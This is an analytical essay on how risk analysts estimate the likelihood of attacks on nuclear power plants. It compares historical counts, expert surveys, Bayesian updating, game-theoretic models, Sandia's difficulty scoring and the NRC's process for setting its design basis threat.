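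The estimated frequency also depends on what counts as an attack. In 1973 guerrillas briefly seized the unfinished Atucha plant in Argentina. Bombs went off at Fessenheim in France in 1975, and the Basque separatist group ETA killed two workers with a bomb at Lemóniz in Spain in 1978. In January 1982 attackers fired rockets at the Superphénix reactor in France, and that December a member of the African National Congress's armed wing set off mines at Koeberg in South Africa. None of these plants was operating yet. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the operating Doel plant in Belgium, which wrecked the turbine but didn't harm the reactor. In March 2022 Russian troops seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine.

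Using only these seven incidents and 20,000 reactor-years, widening the definition step by step changes the result as follows:

| What counts as an attack | Incidents | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist assault on an operating plant | 0 | None observed | 1.5 |
| The above, plus sabotage of an operating plant | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| The above, plus seizure by an army | 2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
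| The above, plus attacks on unfinished plants | 7 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

The list of incidents is incomplete, so the counts are minimums. The rate in the last row is somewhat too high, because the 20,000 reactor-years exclude the time plants spent under construction. A wider definition could include other incidents. In October 2017, Greenpeace activists who meant no damage entered the grounds of the Cattenom plant in France and let off fireworks. In 2015, Belgian police found that suspects linked to Islamic State had secretly filmed the home of a nuclear research official, which could count as an attempted attack or as preparation for one, depending on the definition.

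An analyst cannot choose the definition of an attack that gives the most data, because P_A, P_E and C must all apply to the same kind of attack. If someone counts the Doel sabotage in P_A, then multiplies by the chance that an armed team defeats the guards and by the cost of a damaged core, the result is not the risk of any one kind of attack.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Five of the seven incidents took place between 1973 and 1982, although the world's reactors had accumulated less than a fifth of their operating time by the end of that period. This was partly because there were more unfinished plants to attack, but also because several violent campaigns were under way at once. An analyst who thinks older decades are a poor guide to the present could use only the last ten years, or about 4,000 reactor-years. There were no terrorist assaults in that time, but because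 the record is shorter, the upper bound rises from 1.5 to 7.5 in 10,000.

In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) consider historical rates suitable for well-understood hazards, but warn that an inventive adversary may devise a form of attack with no history. *Risk Assessment for Nuclear Terrorism Probability* describes a model that starts with a historical frequency of nuclear terrorism, then adjusts it for the particular target and other factors. These adjustments may make the estimate more relevant, but they require the kind of judgement that counting past attacks was supposed to avoid.

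Counting works better for events that happen more often. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) uses a study that found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information from the American defence establishment from 1985 to 2017. With a workforce of two to three million, that is about one person in a million per year. To allow for undetected spies, Bryant assumes that investigators catch only one in ten, which raises the rate to one in 100,000. A system with 200 operators then has a 0.002 probability of including such a spy. The 83 cases are solid evidence, but the factor of ten is a guess, and it changes the result more than any plausible error in the count. Bryant also assumes that all employees are equally likely to spy.

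### Asking experts

When there are few past attacks to count, analysts can ask experts. In a structured elicitation, they define the event exactly, choose experts with different backgrounds, and ask each for a range as well as a best estimate. They also record the reasoning, let the experts see one another's arguments, and combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The NRC has guidance for this, and the National Academies concluded in 2016 that elicitation could produce likelihood estimates for terrorist attacks on nuclear plants.

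The best precedent for estimating attack frequency comes from reactor safety. No plant has ever had a large break in its main cooling pipes, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked experts how often to expect one. Their estimates were uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but still gave meaningful insights into risk, according to the American Nuclear Society slides.

The method assumes that the experts have relevant knowledge. Pipe specialists have seen thousands of smaller cracks and leaks and understand how cracks grow. People who study terrorism have seen many attacks, but few that resemble an assault on a reactor. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which experts have predictive knowledge from topics on which they do not, and warns about overconfidence. Training helps with overconfidence, and Bryant reports that after it,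 about 85 percent of people give 90 percent ranges that contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. But trainers can only use questions whose answers they know, and good calibration on those may not carry over to predictions about next year's terrorist attacks.

A well-known survey gives some idea of how experts perform. In 2004 and 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security about the chances of attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, compared the answers with what happened. For the ten years to about 2015 the experts gave these probabilities:

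| Type of attack | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

None of the four had occurred by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, nearly twenty years later. They call the experts' predictions poor. That may be a little harsh for a single decade, since an event with a 29 percent chance usually does not happen. If the four risks were independent, the averages imply a 20 percent chance of a decade without any of these attacks, and the medians imply 33 percent. The outcome is therefore evidence against the predictions of the group as a whole, though not decisive, and stronger evidence against those of the pessimists. An expert who answered 50 percent to all four questions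 gave the actual outcome a 6 percent chance, while one who answered 5 percent each time gave it 81 percent.

The experts' answers give more reason to doubt them than the outcome does. On every ten-year question, the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They also clustered around 50 percent, a figure people often give when they have no idea. On the dirty bomb question, about 21 percent of respondents gave a figure in the fifties, compared with 6 percent in the forties and 1 percent in the sixties. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15 percent over both five and ten years, as if the second five years added no risk.

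Carl Bialik, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist whose article Baxter and colleagues also excerpt, suspected a bias toward overestimating threats. Specialists in a threat gain prominence and funding when it looks large. The bias can also arise without dishonesty, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it.

How the survey was later used supports the 2020 workshop participants who feared misuse. Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, and only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results. Another 15 expressed some concern but still used the figures. Most of the rest repeated the figures without any caveat.

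*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) observes that existing numerical models of nuclear terrorism also differ enormously in their methods and results. A careful elicitation would probably do better than Lugar's questionnaire, which did not ask for ranges or reasons. But much of the disagreement is probably about the world, so better questions would make it clearer but would not resolve it.

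### Updating an estimate with the record

Bayesian updating combines an expert's opinion with a count. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believed before seeing the record, and Bayes' theorem gives the revised distribution. A convenient way to describe a prior for a rate is as an imaginary record of a attacks in b reactor-years. If the real record contains k attacks in N reactor-years, the revised average rate is:

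(a + k) ÷ (b + N)

Suppose two experts both expect one attack per 1,000 reactor-years. The first holds this view loosely, as if it came from a record of one attack in 1,000 reactor-years. The second holds it firmly, as if it came from ten attacks in 10,000 reactor-years. Both then learn of another 20,000 reactor-years without an attack. The first expert's estimate falls to 1 ÷ 21,000, or about 0.5 attacks per 10,000 reactor-years, and the second's falls to 10 ÷ 30,000, or about 3.3. Their estimates now differ by a factor of seven because the second expert was more confident at the start.

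An analyst who wants to use this method must therefore ask experts how sure they are. Lugar did not, but Booker and colleagues tried the method on his survey as an illustration, treating the spread of answers as the prior. Learning that no nuclear attack had occurred lowered the average five-year probability from 16.4 to 12.8 percent, and the ten-year probability from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. A single period without an attack is weak evidence against such a broad spread of opinion.

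Updating also assumes that the rate stays roughly constant while the evidence accumulates. Analysts can relax this assumption by giving old years less weight, but they then have to choose how fast evidence goes out of date. The method's advantage is that it makes these choices explicit, so two people who disagree about P_A can at least find out whether they disagree about the record, its relevance or their starting point.

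### Short-term estimates from intelligence

Intelligence and current threat levels can inform an estimate of attack frequency for next week, but not for the next forty years. Donnelly and Harvey, in *Applications of Nuclear Safety Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Nuclear Security*, propose using them to calculate a plant's security risk in real time, so that managers can deploy guards where they are most useful. Even Wyss accepts P_A for this purpose, including in a rough, qualitative form.

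Suppose that the chance of an assault in an ordinary week is one in 100,000, and that intelligence agencies would issue a warning before half of all real assaults. They also issue false warnings in one week out of a hundred. After a warning, the probability of an assault that week is about:

(0.5 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

The warning raises the estimated risk of an assault fiftyfold, but only to one in 2,000. That could justify cancelling leave and adding patrols for a week, but not building a wall, which would take longer to finish than the warning lasts.

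This method assumes that plotters leave traces and that someone sees them in time. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* argues that intelligence about such threats is deficient or comes too late to prepare for an attack. A lack of warnings is particularly hard to interpret. In the example, a week without a warning only halves the risk, because the agencies miss half of all assaults. If they missed nine in ten, a week without a warning would barely reduce the risk.

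### What a wide range can rule out

An uncertain estimate of P_A can still guide a decision if the decision comes out the same way across the whole range. This is the reply to critics, who often object that any honest estimate will be too uncertain to use. If assaults on the plant in the examples occur between once in a million years and once in 10,000 years, the yearly risk is between $1,000 and $100,000. Across this hundredfold range, the risk from assaults never exceeds the risk from the pipe break. A new barrier that cost $1 million a year and protected only against assaults could not pay for itself, because removing the risk would save at most $100,000 a year.

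The conclusion also holds despite some of the earlier disputes. An analyst who uses the full record gets a bound of 1.5 in 10,000, so the barrier could save at most $150,000 a year, while one who uses only the last ten years gets 7.5 in 10,000, or at most $750,000 a year. Both should reject the barrier, even though their bounds differ by a factor of five. They can also calculate how frequent assaults would have to be for the barrier to be worth its price.

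This reasoning has an important limit because the record comes from plants that had guards, and the guards may be one reason it is empty. An upper bound from guarded plants can be a reason not to add a barrier, but it does not show what would happen if the owner dismissed the guards.

A range can also be too wide to settle a decision. If the frequency could be as high as one in 100 years, the yearly risk could reach $10 million, and the barrier might or might not be worth its cost. Pinker noticed the same difficulty in Lugar's results. Most respondents put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack between 10 and 50 percent, and the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. Such a range can show that the threat deserves some money, but it leaves the amount very uncertain.

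Governments already publish ranges of this kind. One edition of the British national risk register put the chance of a larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 1 to 5 percent, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A planner can use this range to decide that the danger is worth preparing for, but not to choose between two similar sensors. Wyss similarly thinks that quantified estimates may help with broad comparisons, such as safety against security, but that in comparisons between similar risks the uncertainty could obscure a choice that would otherwise be clear.

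## The case for analysing the attacker's choice

An attack happens because somebody decides to carry it out, usually after looking at the defences. Wyss therefore objects to using P_A in the risk formula even when analysts can estimate it. Once a plant's owner acts on the result by hiring or dismissing guards, attackers have new reasons to choose or avoid that plant, and the old estimate no longer holds. The alternative is to start with what attackers want and can do, then work out which attacks they would choose.

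### How the terms depend on one another

The formula R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C is sound at any given moment. Errors arise when an analyst changes one term and leaves the others alone, for example to calculate the benefit of a new fence.

P_A depends on the other two terms because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed and do the harm they want. P_E also depends on who decides to attack. Durán and colleagues point out that attackers gather the people and weapons they think they need, or pick a target they can manage with what they have. Groups that attack a well-guarded plant are therefore likely to be stronger than average.

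Attackers also choose when to attack. Suppose the guards have a 0.9 probability of defeating an assault on nine nights out of ten, but 0.4 on the tenth, when a camera is out of order. On a random night, P_E is 0.85. A group that waits for the camera to fail faces a P_E of 0.4, so its chance of success is 0.6 instead of 0.15.

Even a long record of past attacks can mislead a defender who ignores how attackers made their choices. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented example with two methods of attack:

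| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against method A. But method B works better for both kinds of attacker, and its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. If the new defences push elite attackers towards method B, those attackers will succeed more often than before.

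### When one site gets stronger

Imagine two plants, North and South, where a successful attack would cost $10 billion. P_E is 0.7 at North and 0.8 at South. A group that wants to do as much damage as possible will choose North, where the expected loss is $3 billion rather than $2 billion. North's owner then raises its P_E to 0.9. The benefit depends on what the group does next:

| The group's response | Expected loss | Benefit of strengthening North |
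|---|---|---|
| Attacks North anyway | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Switches to South | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Gives up | None | $3 billion |

An analyst who keeps P_A fixed assumes that the group attacks North anyway. The calculated benefit is $2 billion per attempt if P_A is 1, and $200,000 a year if P_A is one in 10,000 per year. Neither calculation includes threat shifting, which would halve the benefit, or deterrence, which would raise it by half.

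If the group would switch targets, only the improvement that brings North's P_E up to 0.8 helps. Above 0.8, South is the better target, and further spending at North achieves nothing. North's owner may still be pleased, because the group would attack South instead.

Strengthening a site can even increase the expected loss. Suppose the group cares only about succeeding, and that a successful attack on South would cost $30 billion. The group would still have chosen North at first, for an expected loss of $3 billion. After North is strengthened, the group chooses South, where the expected loss is 0.2 × $30 billion, or $6 billion.

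Attackers look for weak points. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes how the terrorists who destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 checked in their bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. Staff at Frankfurt and London transferred the bag without inspecting it because they assumed that the airport of origin had done so.

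How much threat shifting matters depends on what else there is to attack. In *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, Bier and Gutfraind (2019) measure how "defensible" a set of targets is by dividing the value that a defence saves by the value of the whole set. Suppose there are ten targets worth $1 billion each, an attacker can destroy one, and a defender can fully protect one. If the attacker sees the defences, protection saves nothing, because nine equally valuable targets remain. If one of the ten is instead worth $10 billion, protecting it cuts the loss from $10 billion to $1 billion, which saves $9 billion of the $19 billion total, or 47 percent. Against an attacker who strikes at random, the same protection would save only about 5 percent on average.

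A defence can therefore be worth much less, or much more, against an intelligent attacker than against a random one. Knife and car attacks resemble the ten equal targets, and Bier and Gutfraind suggest that in such cases money may do more good if spent on emergency response or on deterring attackers by threatening retaliation. Nuclear plants may be closer to the single valuable target, though a group that only wants to kill many people has plenty of other targets.

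### Are attacks rare because the guards are good?

Deterrence matters most when somebody proposes to save money because attacks are rare. Such proposals were often discussed in the 1990s for the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites. Political and budget pressures were changing security policy, and one idea was to lower the attack frequency in the department's risk equation to match an apparent decline in the threat. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper from Ogden Environmental and Energy Services, argued that attacks were rare because protection made the sites "hard" targets, not because adversaries lacked interest.

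A record without attacks could mean that the defences deter attackers or that few groups consider attacking. Suppose a group seriously considers attacking a site once in 100 years, and the defences deter 99 groups in 100. Attacks then occur once in 10,000 years. The frequency is the same if a group considers attacking only once in 5,000 years and the defences deter half of such groups. Now suppose the department dismisses some guards, so that half of all interested groups attack in either case. Attacks become fifty times as frequent in the first case, at one in 200 years, but remain at one in 10,000 years in the second. Someone who used one attack in 10,000 years in the risk equation would calculate the same saving for both cases.

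Counting more years without an attack cannot separate the two explanations, because it measures only the product of interest and willingness to go ahead. Evidence about groups that considered an attack and dropped it would be more useful. Captured plans, interrogations and intercepted messages sometimes show why a group chose another target. For example, al Qaeda operatives rejected a nuclear plant partly because they wrongly thought its airspace was protected, so a defence that did not exist helped deter them.

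Investigators could also compare sites. If strong protection deters attackers, poorly protected sites with similar appeal should suffer more attacks, and scouting and attempts to recruit insiders should continue at protected sites even without assaults. If nobody is interested in attacking, scouting and recruitment attempts should be rare everywhere. The attacks on unfinished reactors in the 1970s and early 1980s give some support to the deterrence explanation, since these sites presumably had weaker security than operating plants. But some of the attackers wanted to stop construction or avoid releasing radiation, and would have preferred unfinished plants regardless of the security at operating ones.

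The best test would be to change security at some randomly chosen sites and not at others, then watch for attacks and signs of interest from potential attackers. Few governments would weaken protection at a nuclear site for such a test.

The Ogden paper instead proposed using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which breaks a large judgement into smaller ones, to give the protection system credit for deterrence. It used insiders as its example. The technique makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the scores still depend on someone's opinion of what deters an insider, which was the point in dispute.

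### The bioterrorism assessment

A similar dispute arose over a much larger exercise, the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2006 assessment of the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. Its analysts used an event tree, which represents an attack as a series of branches, each with its own probability. Some branches represented chance events and others the terrorists' decisions, but experts supplied probabilities for both.

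In 2008, a National Research Council committee reviewed a terrorism risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said DHS should treat terrorists as intelligent people who watch American defences and pursue their own aims. The committee also criticised the model's mathematics and complexity, and recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

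The committee also wanted to delete the branch for how often terrorists start an attack, which it called "a distracting embellishment". So its alternatives would mainly derive which attack terrorists choose once they have decided to attack. They would not give the yearly frequency needed to compare attacks with accidents.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that the experts were intelligence analysts who had already considered the terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. According to the department, one committee member had defended this possibility at a meeting. A simpler analysis without the event tree had also confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the rankings. DHS added that risk analysts disagreed about whether expert probabilities were suitable for terrorism, so using them was no reason to discard the whole assessment.

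That fairly answers the charge that DHS had ignored the terrorists' intelligence, but it does not account for terrorists adapting to defences. If the government announces a large stockpile of anthrax vaccine, the terrorists may switch to another agent, but the probabilities will stay the same until somebody asks the analysts for new ones.

DHS had stronger objections to the alternatives. Two of them assumed that terrorists would choose whatever did the most damage. DHS pointed out that its own scientists, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that terrorists would know less. An analyst would therefore need data on what damage the terrorists expected to cause, and no such data existed.

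The committee accepted that planning for the most damaging attack is conservative. It argued that if terrorists have some other aim, the defender will do better than the model predicts. This is a good reason to treat the model's answer as an upper limit on the harm, if the list of attacks and the damage estimates are right, but a weaker reason to spend money as the model recommends, because the worst attack may be one that no terrorist would think of or want. Both sides also had their own work to defend, as the committee's chairman and another member had helped develop two of the alternatives.

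### Deriving the choice from game theory

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can express the attacker's choice as a number. Suppose a defender has one mobile team that can fully protect either of two sites. An attack would cost $10 billion at the first site and $5 billion at the second if the site attacked were unprotected. The attacker must choose a site without knowing where the team is.

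If the team always stayed at the first site, the attacker would go to the second, so the defender does best by being unpredictable. Let p be the probability that the team is at the first site. The attacker expects to cause (1 − p) × $10 billion of damage at the first site and p × $5 billion at the second. These are equal when p is 2/3, so neither site is then a better target. A similar calculation for the attacker gives a probability of 1/3 of attacking the first site and 2/3 of attacking the second. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

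The calculation produces the probabilities of attack. The attacker chooses the less valuable site twice as often as the other, because the team usually guards the more valuable one. The expected loss is about $3.3 billion per attack. An attacker with a better opportunity elsewhere would attack neither site, so an analyst can also represent deterrence.

Wyss doubts that this works for real security problems, because the many possible attackers and targets make the mathematics difficult. He also thinks the uncertainties are too large for rare attacks with extreme consequences. Banks, Gallego and colleagues list further criticisms in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020). The standard theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes, although attackers conceal their beliefs. It also assumes that opponents have unlimited powers of calculation, while experiments show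 that people often behave differently. A game may also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them.

Banks and colleagues regard none of these criticisms as decisive, but prefer a method called adversarial risk analysis. The analyst takes only the defender's side and assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, believe and be able to do. A computer uses these probabilities to draw a possible attacker at random, finds that attacker's best choice, and repeats this thousands of times. If 2,300 of 10,000 simulated attackers choose the port, the estimated probability of an attack there is 0.23. The analyst can also allow for attackers who follow a habit or a rule of thumb instead of calculating the best move.

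This partly answers Wyss, since the analyst no longer has to solve everybody's problem at once. The committee on bioterrorism had also described an optimisation method that could handle large problems with ordinary software, so knowing what inputs to use is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, use a simple version that makes this visible. An attacker acts if the chance of success, s, is greater than the lowest chance worth acting on, t. The defender can only guess at both. If the error in the guessed difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

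Probability of acting = Φ((s − t) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose an analyst guesses that a group wants at least a 0.3 chance of success but thinks its chance is only 0.2, with σ at 0.1. The probability of an attack is then about 0.16. If stronger defences lower the group's estimate to 0.1, that probability falls to about 0.02. The model therefore accounts for deterrence, which a fixed P_A leaves out.

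But if the analyst knows very little about the group and sets σ at 0.5, the two probabilities are about 0.42 and 0.34. The less the analyst knows, the closer they get to one half, which would be an absurd estimate for an assault on a nuclear plant. These probabilities also apply only to a group that exists and is considering the attack. To get a yearly frequency, someone still has to estimate how many such groups there are, which is much of what made P_A hard to estimate.

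Breaking the question into parts can at least expose inconsistent thinking. In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people to forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct forecast, then estimated how likely the decision maker was to succeed and what chance of success the decision maker would need in order to act. Nearly 64 percent gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with these two estimates. Letting participants forecast again removed few of the conflicts. This is a reason for caution about direct estimates of P_A, though the participants were not security specialists, and a prime minister's aims are easier to guess than those of a secret cell.

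The attacker may also learn something after the analyst has finished. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. An analyst who considers only these figures will spend the whole budget on defending against B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will try A if it would not, concentrating on B would save an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget would save 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well whatever the attacker may have learned, instead of relying on one forecast.

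### Possible but not useful

Wyss accepts that analysts can put a number on P_A, but does not accept that the number helps with long-term decisions. P_A can change overnight if a new group forms, a weapon becomes cheaper, or another site improves its security, whereas a wall takes years to plan and stands for decades. Managers may also trust P_A too much if analysts report it as a single figure.

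The argument is weaker when every plausible figure leads to the same decision, as with the barrier that cost $1 million a year.

Analysts at Sandia first tried to judge likelihood without estimating P_A. *A total risk assessment methodology for security assessment*, by Wyss, Otero and colleagues, groups attacks that need similar resources and offer similar results, taking into account any targets that attackers are known to favour. An attacker with three comparable options is more likely to choose a particular one than an attacker with thirty. This gives a relative likelihood for each target, but not the number of attackers.

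### Sandia's method, step by step

Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security, Sandia's later method, replaces the likelihood of an attack with its difficulty. Durán and colleagues give two reasons for this change besides the uncertainty of P_A. First, analysts cannot properly add up conditional risks, because an attacker who picks one scenario is not also carrying out the others. Second, P_E against the design basis threat can be a poor guide to improvements. At a site whose guards can usually defeat up to ten attackers, an extra guard hardly changes P_E if the design basis threat is four attackers, because P_E is already close to 1. If the threat is ten, the same guard may raise P_E a great deal.

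The analyst begins with a scenario that gives attackers a reasonable chance of success, above a threshold fixed in advance, and then assesses what people, equipment and skill it would require. Six scores cover preparation: the number of outside attackers, their training, their support network, their tools, the number of insiders and the access those insiders need. Six more cover execution, including ingenuity, stealth, commitment and the complexity of the operation. Each score runs from 0, for something almost anyone could manage, to 4, for something that normally takes elite forces or state backing.

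The analyst squares the twelve scores, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose an armed assault scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0 and 0 for preparation and 1, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 2 for execution. The squares add up to 13 and 19, so:

Difficulty = √(13 + 19) ≈ 5.7

The highest possible difficulty is about 13.9. The analyst then plots each scenario's difficulty against its consequence. An imaginary plant might have these four:

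| Scenario | Difficulty | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Employee sabotages the turbine | 3 | $0.2 billion |
| Armed team destroys the cooling pumps | 6 | $10 billion |
| Armed team attacks the spent fuel | 8 | $6 billion |
| Combined armed and cyberattack | 10 | $12 billion |

The assault on the pumps is fairly easy and very damaging, so it is the first priority. Protecting the spent fuel would achieve little for now, because attackers could do more harm with less effort at the pumps. Managers can make the assault harder, reduce the damage or remove the opportunity. If they raise its difficulty to 9, the attack on the spent fuel becomes the easiest way to do billions of dollars of damage, and preventing it becomes the next priority. The same comparison works across several sites. *Adversarial Risk Assessment* (Wyss, 2019) gives the example of a gun shop that thieves may ignore because a large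 general store sells the same ammunition with less security.

Durán and colleagues applied the method to 14 scenarios for a generic small reactor. Attacks that would melt the core were generally difficult, because attackers would have to disable several systems. One of these attacks was only moderately difficult, but a simple change to the reactor building would fix the weakness. Attacks that would only damage property were fairly easy. The method succeeded in finding a cheap fix at the design stage without an estimate of P_A.

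The scores are less reliable than the square root makes them look. An attack whose only requirement is something only a state can provide scores 4. An attack with five moderate requirements, each scoring 2, scores about 4.5 and so counts as harder, even though a well-organised gang might be able to carry out that attack but not the first. Durán and colleagues weight every score equally because they found no reason to do otherwise, but that isn't evidence that the weights are equal.

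### Which attackers exist?

Difficulty is a property of the target, so an analyst can assess it without knowing who might attack. Wyss says that it also changes more slowly than P_A, which is probably true of walls but less true of attacks that depend on new technology, such as cheap drones. But to judge whether security is good enough, a manager must ask whether the easiest attacks are difficult enough to deter "the adversaries we are concerned about". An attack that only a state could carry out may need no further defence if no state would try it, but the same difficulty score offers little reassurance if a hostile state might.

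Managers make a similar judgement when they compare an easy attack that does little damage with a hard one that does a great deal. As in the earlier comparison of turbine sabotage with an armed assault, the ranking depends on how often people attempt each, which the plot cannot show. The plot can rank two scenarios only when one is both easier and more damaging, and even then attackers may prefer the other for their own reasons.

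The method requires less than a yearly frequency, since a manager can often say that criminal gangs are a concern and foreign commandos are not without estimating a number for either. It still relies on beliefs about who might attack. Durán and colleagues acknowledge this in one of their examples. A manager responsible for several sites would normally refuse to pay for improvements at one because attacks on the others would be easier and more damaging. If credible attackers are known to have singled out that site, the manager may decide to pay anyway.

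## Whether choosing the assumed attack is itself a judgement of likelihood

Anyone who assumes an attack must decide which attackers are a concern. The NRC does this for American nuclear plants when it writes the design basis threat. It has to decide, for example, the largest truck bomb to include.

### One or zero

Suppose that analysts could list every kind of attack on a plant. The yearly risk from attack i would be:

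fᵢ × (1 − P_E,i) × Cᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of that attack, and the other terms are those of the earlier risk formula. A regulator who sets a design basis threat in effect replaces each fᵢ with a weight, wᵢ:

- wᵢ = 1 if the attack is in the design basis threat
- wᵢ = 0 if it is not

The owner must be able to defeat every attack with a weight of 1 and need not prepare for the rest. The objection is that choosing which attacks get a weight of 1 is still a judgement of likelihood, made as a yes-or-no choice. Two attacks can be almost equally likely, yet the owner must prepare for one and can ignore the other because the boundary falls between them.

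A hypothetical plant has a design basis threat of five attackers. Its guards defeat groups of up to five nine times in ten, but larger groups only three times in ten. An attack by the assumed group of five therefore has a 0.1 chance of success. If one attack in five would come from a larger group, the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.22.

Setting P_A to 1 does not correct this error, because P_A concerns only whether anyone attacks, not how many attackers there are. An analyst could estimate the share of larger groups from attacks elsewhere without knowing how often anyone attacks a nuclear plant. But whether it is acceptable to leave those groups out does depend on that frequency, since the omission matters a great deal if attacks come once a century and very little if they come once in a million years.

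### How the NRC set the threat in 2003

The NRC issued its first design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant that same year. After the attacks of September 2001, it revised the threat again in orders to plant owners dated 29 April 2003.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO reported that NRC staff screened each weapon, tactic or other capability attackers might have. They dropped those that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group would. For the rest, they considered who had used the capability, how often, against what kind of target, and whether it was used in a stable country or during a civil war. These questions are largely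 about likelihood, although nobody turned the answers into a yearly rate.

The staff set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number partly because the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger cell before it struck. They also had to decide how to count the September 2001 attacks, in which 19 men hijacked four aircraft. The US government's main terrorism report for that year described four separate hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation counted one act by four teams. The staff concluded that several such teams would not necessarily attack a single nuclear plant.

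The exact number of attackers is secret. Kirkham and Kuperman's working paper *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, University of Texas at Austin, 2013) cites a press report that it is five or six, up from three before 2001.

Cost and feasibility became considerations when the NRC sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other agencies in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb. It argued that such a large bomb was improbable, that the police would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away. The NRC staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed, explaining that terrorists had rarely used larger ones and that including one would not be reasonable or practical.

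The institute also estimated that defending against one of the proposed weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff removed several weapons, again because terrorists had rarely used them. The commissioners then removed two more that the staff had kept. Investigators had found one of these in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner agreed that attackers were increasingly likely to use such weapons, but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. Another supported including one of the two because he thought the defence was affordable.

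The commissioners kept the possibility that an employee would actively help the attackers, but added that background checks, drug testing and psychological evaluations could make this less likely. So they adjusted for likelihood even within the assumed attack.

NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence, not from the industry's objections. GAO did not find otherwise, but concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence because the same staff assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments. The Department of Energy worked from similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and past vehicle bombs, yet the threat it assumed for sites at risk of radioactive sabotage included weapons that the NRC left out. The two agencies may have read the evidence differently, but they were also setting the threat for different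 guard forces.

### Twelve factors and a limit on private guards

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the assumed threat by regulation and to consider twelve factors. These included the September 2001 attacks, several coordinated teams, help from several employees, suicide attacks, attacks by air and water, large explosives and long-lasting fires. Most of the factors refer to the "potential" for some kind of attack, and none mentions frequency. The law did not require the NRC to include every factor in the revised threat.

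The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule of 2007 broadened the threat by adding attackers who could work in several teams, bombs carried by boat, and cyberattacks. In *Design Basis Threat*, the notice that explains the rule, the agency rejected the idea that the threat should cover every conceivable attack, since people can always imagine another. Its staff instead look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for.

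This test requires much less evidence than estimating a frequency does. A single captured training manual could be enough to add a tactic that nobody has ever used. But the test also depends on what the intelligence agencies have discovered. If a group has discussed a tactic without the agencies finding out, that tactic is left out of the assumed threat, however easy it would be to carry out.

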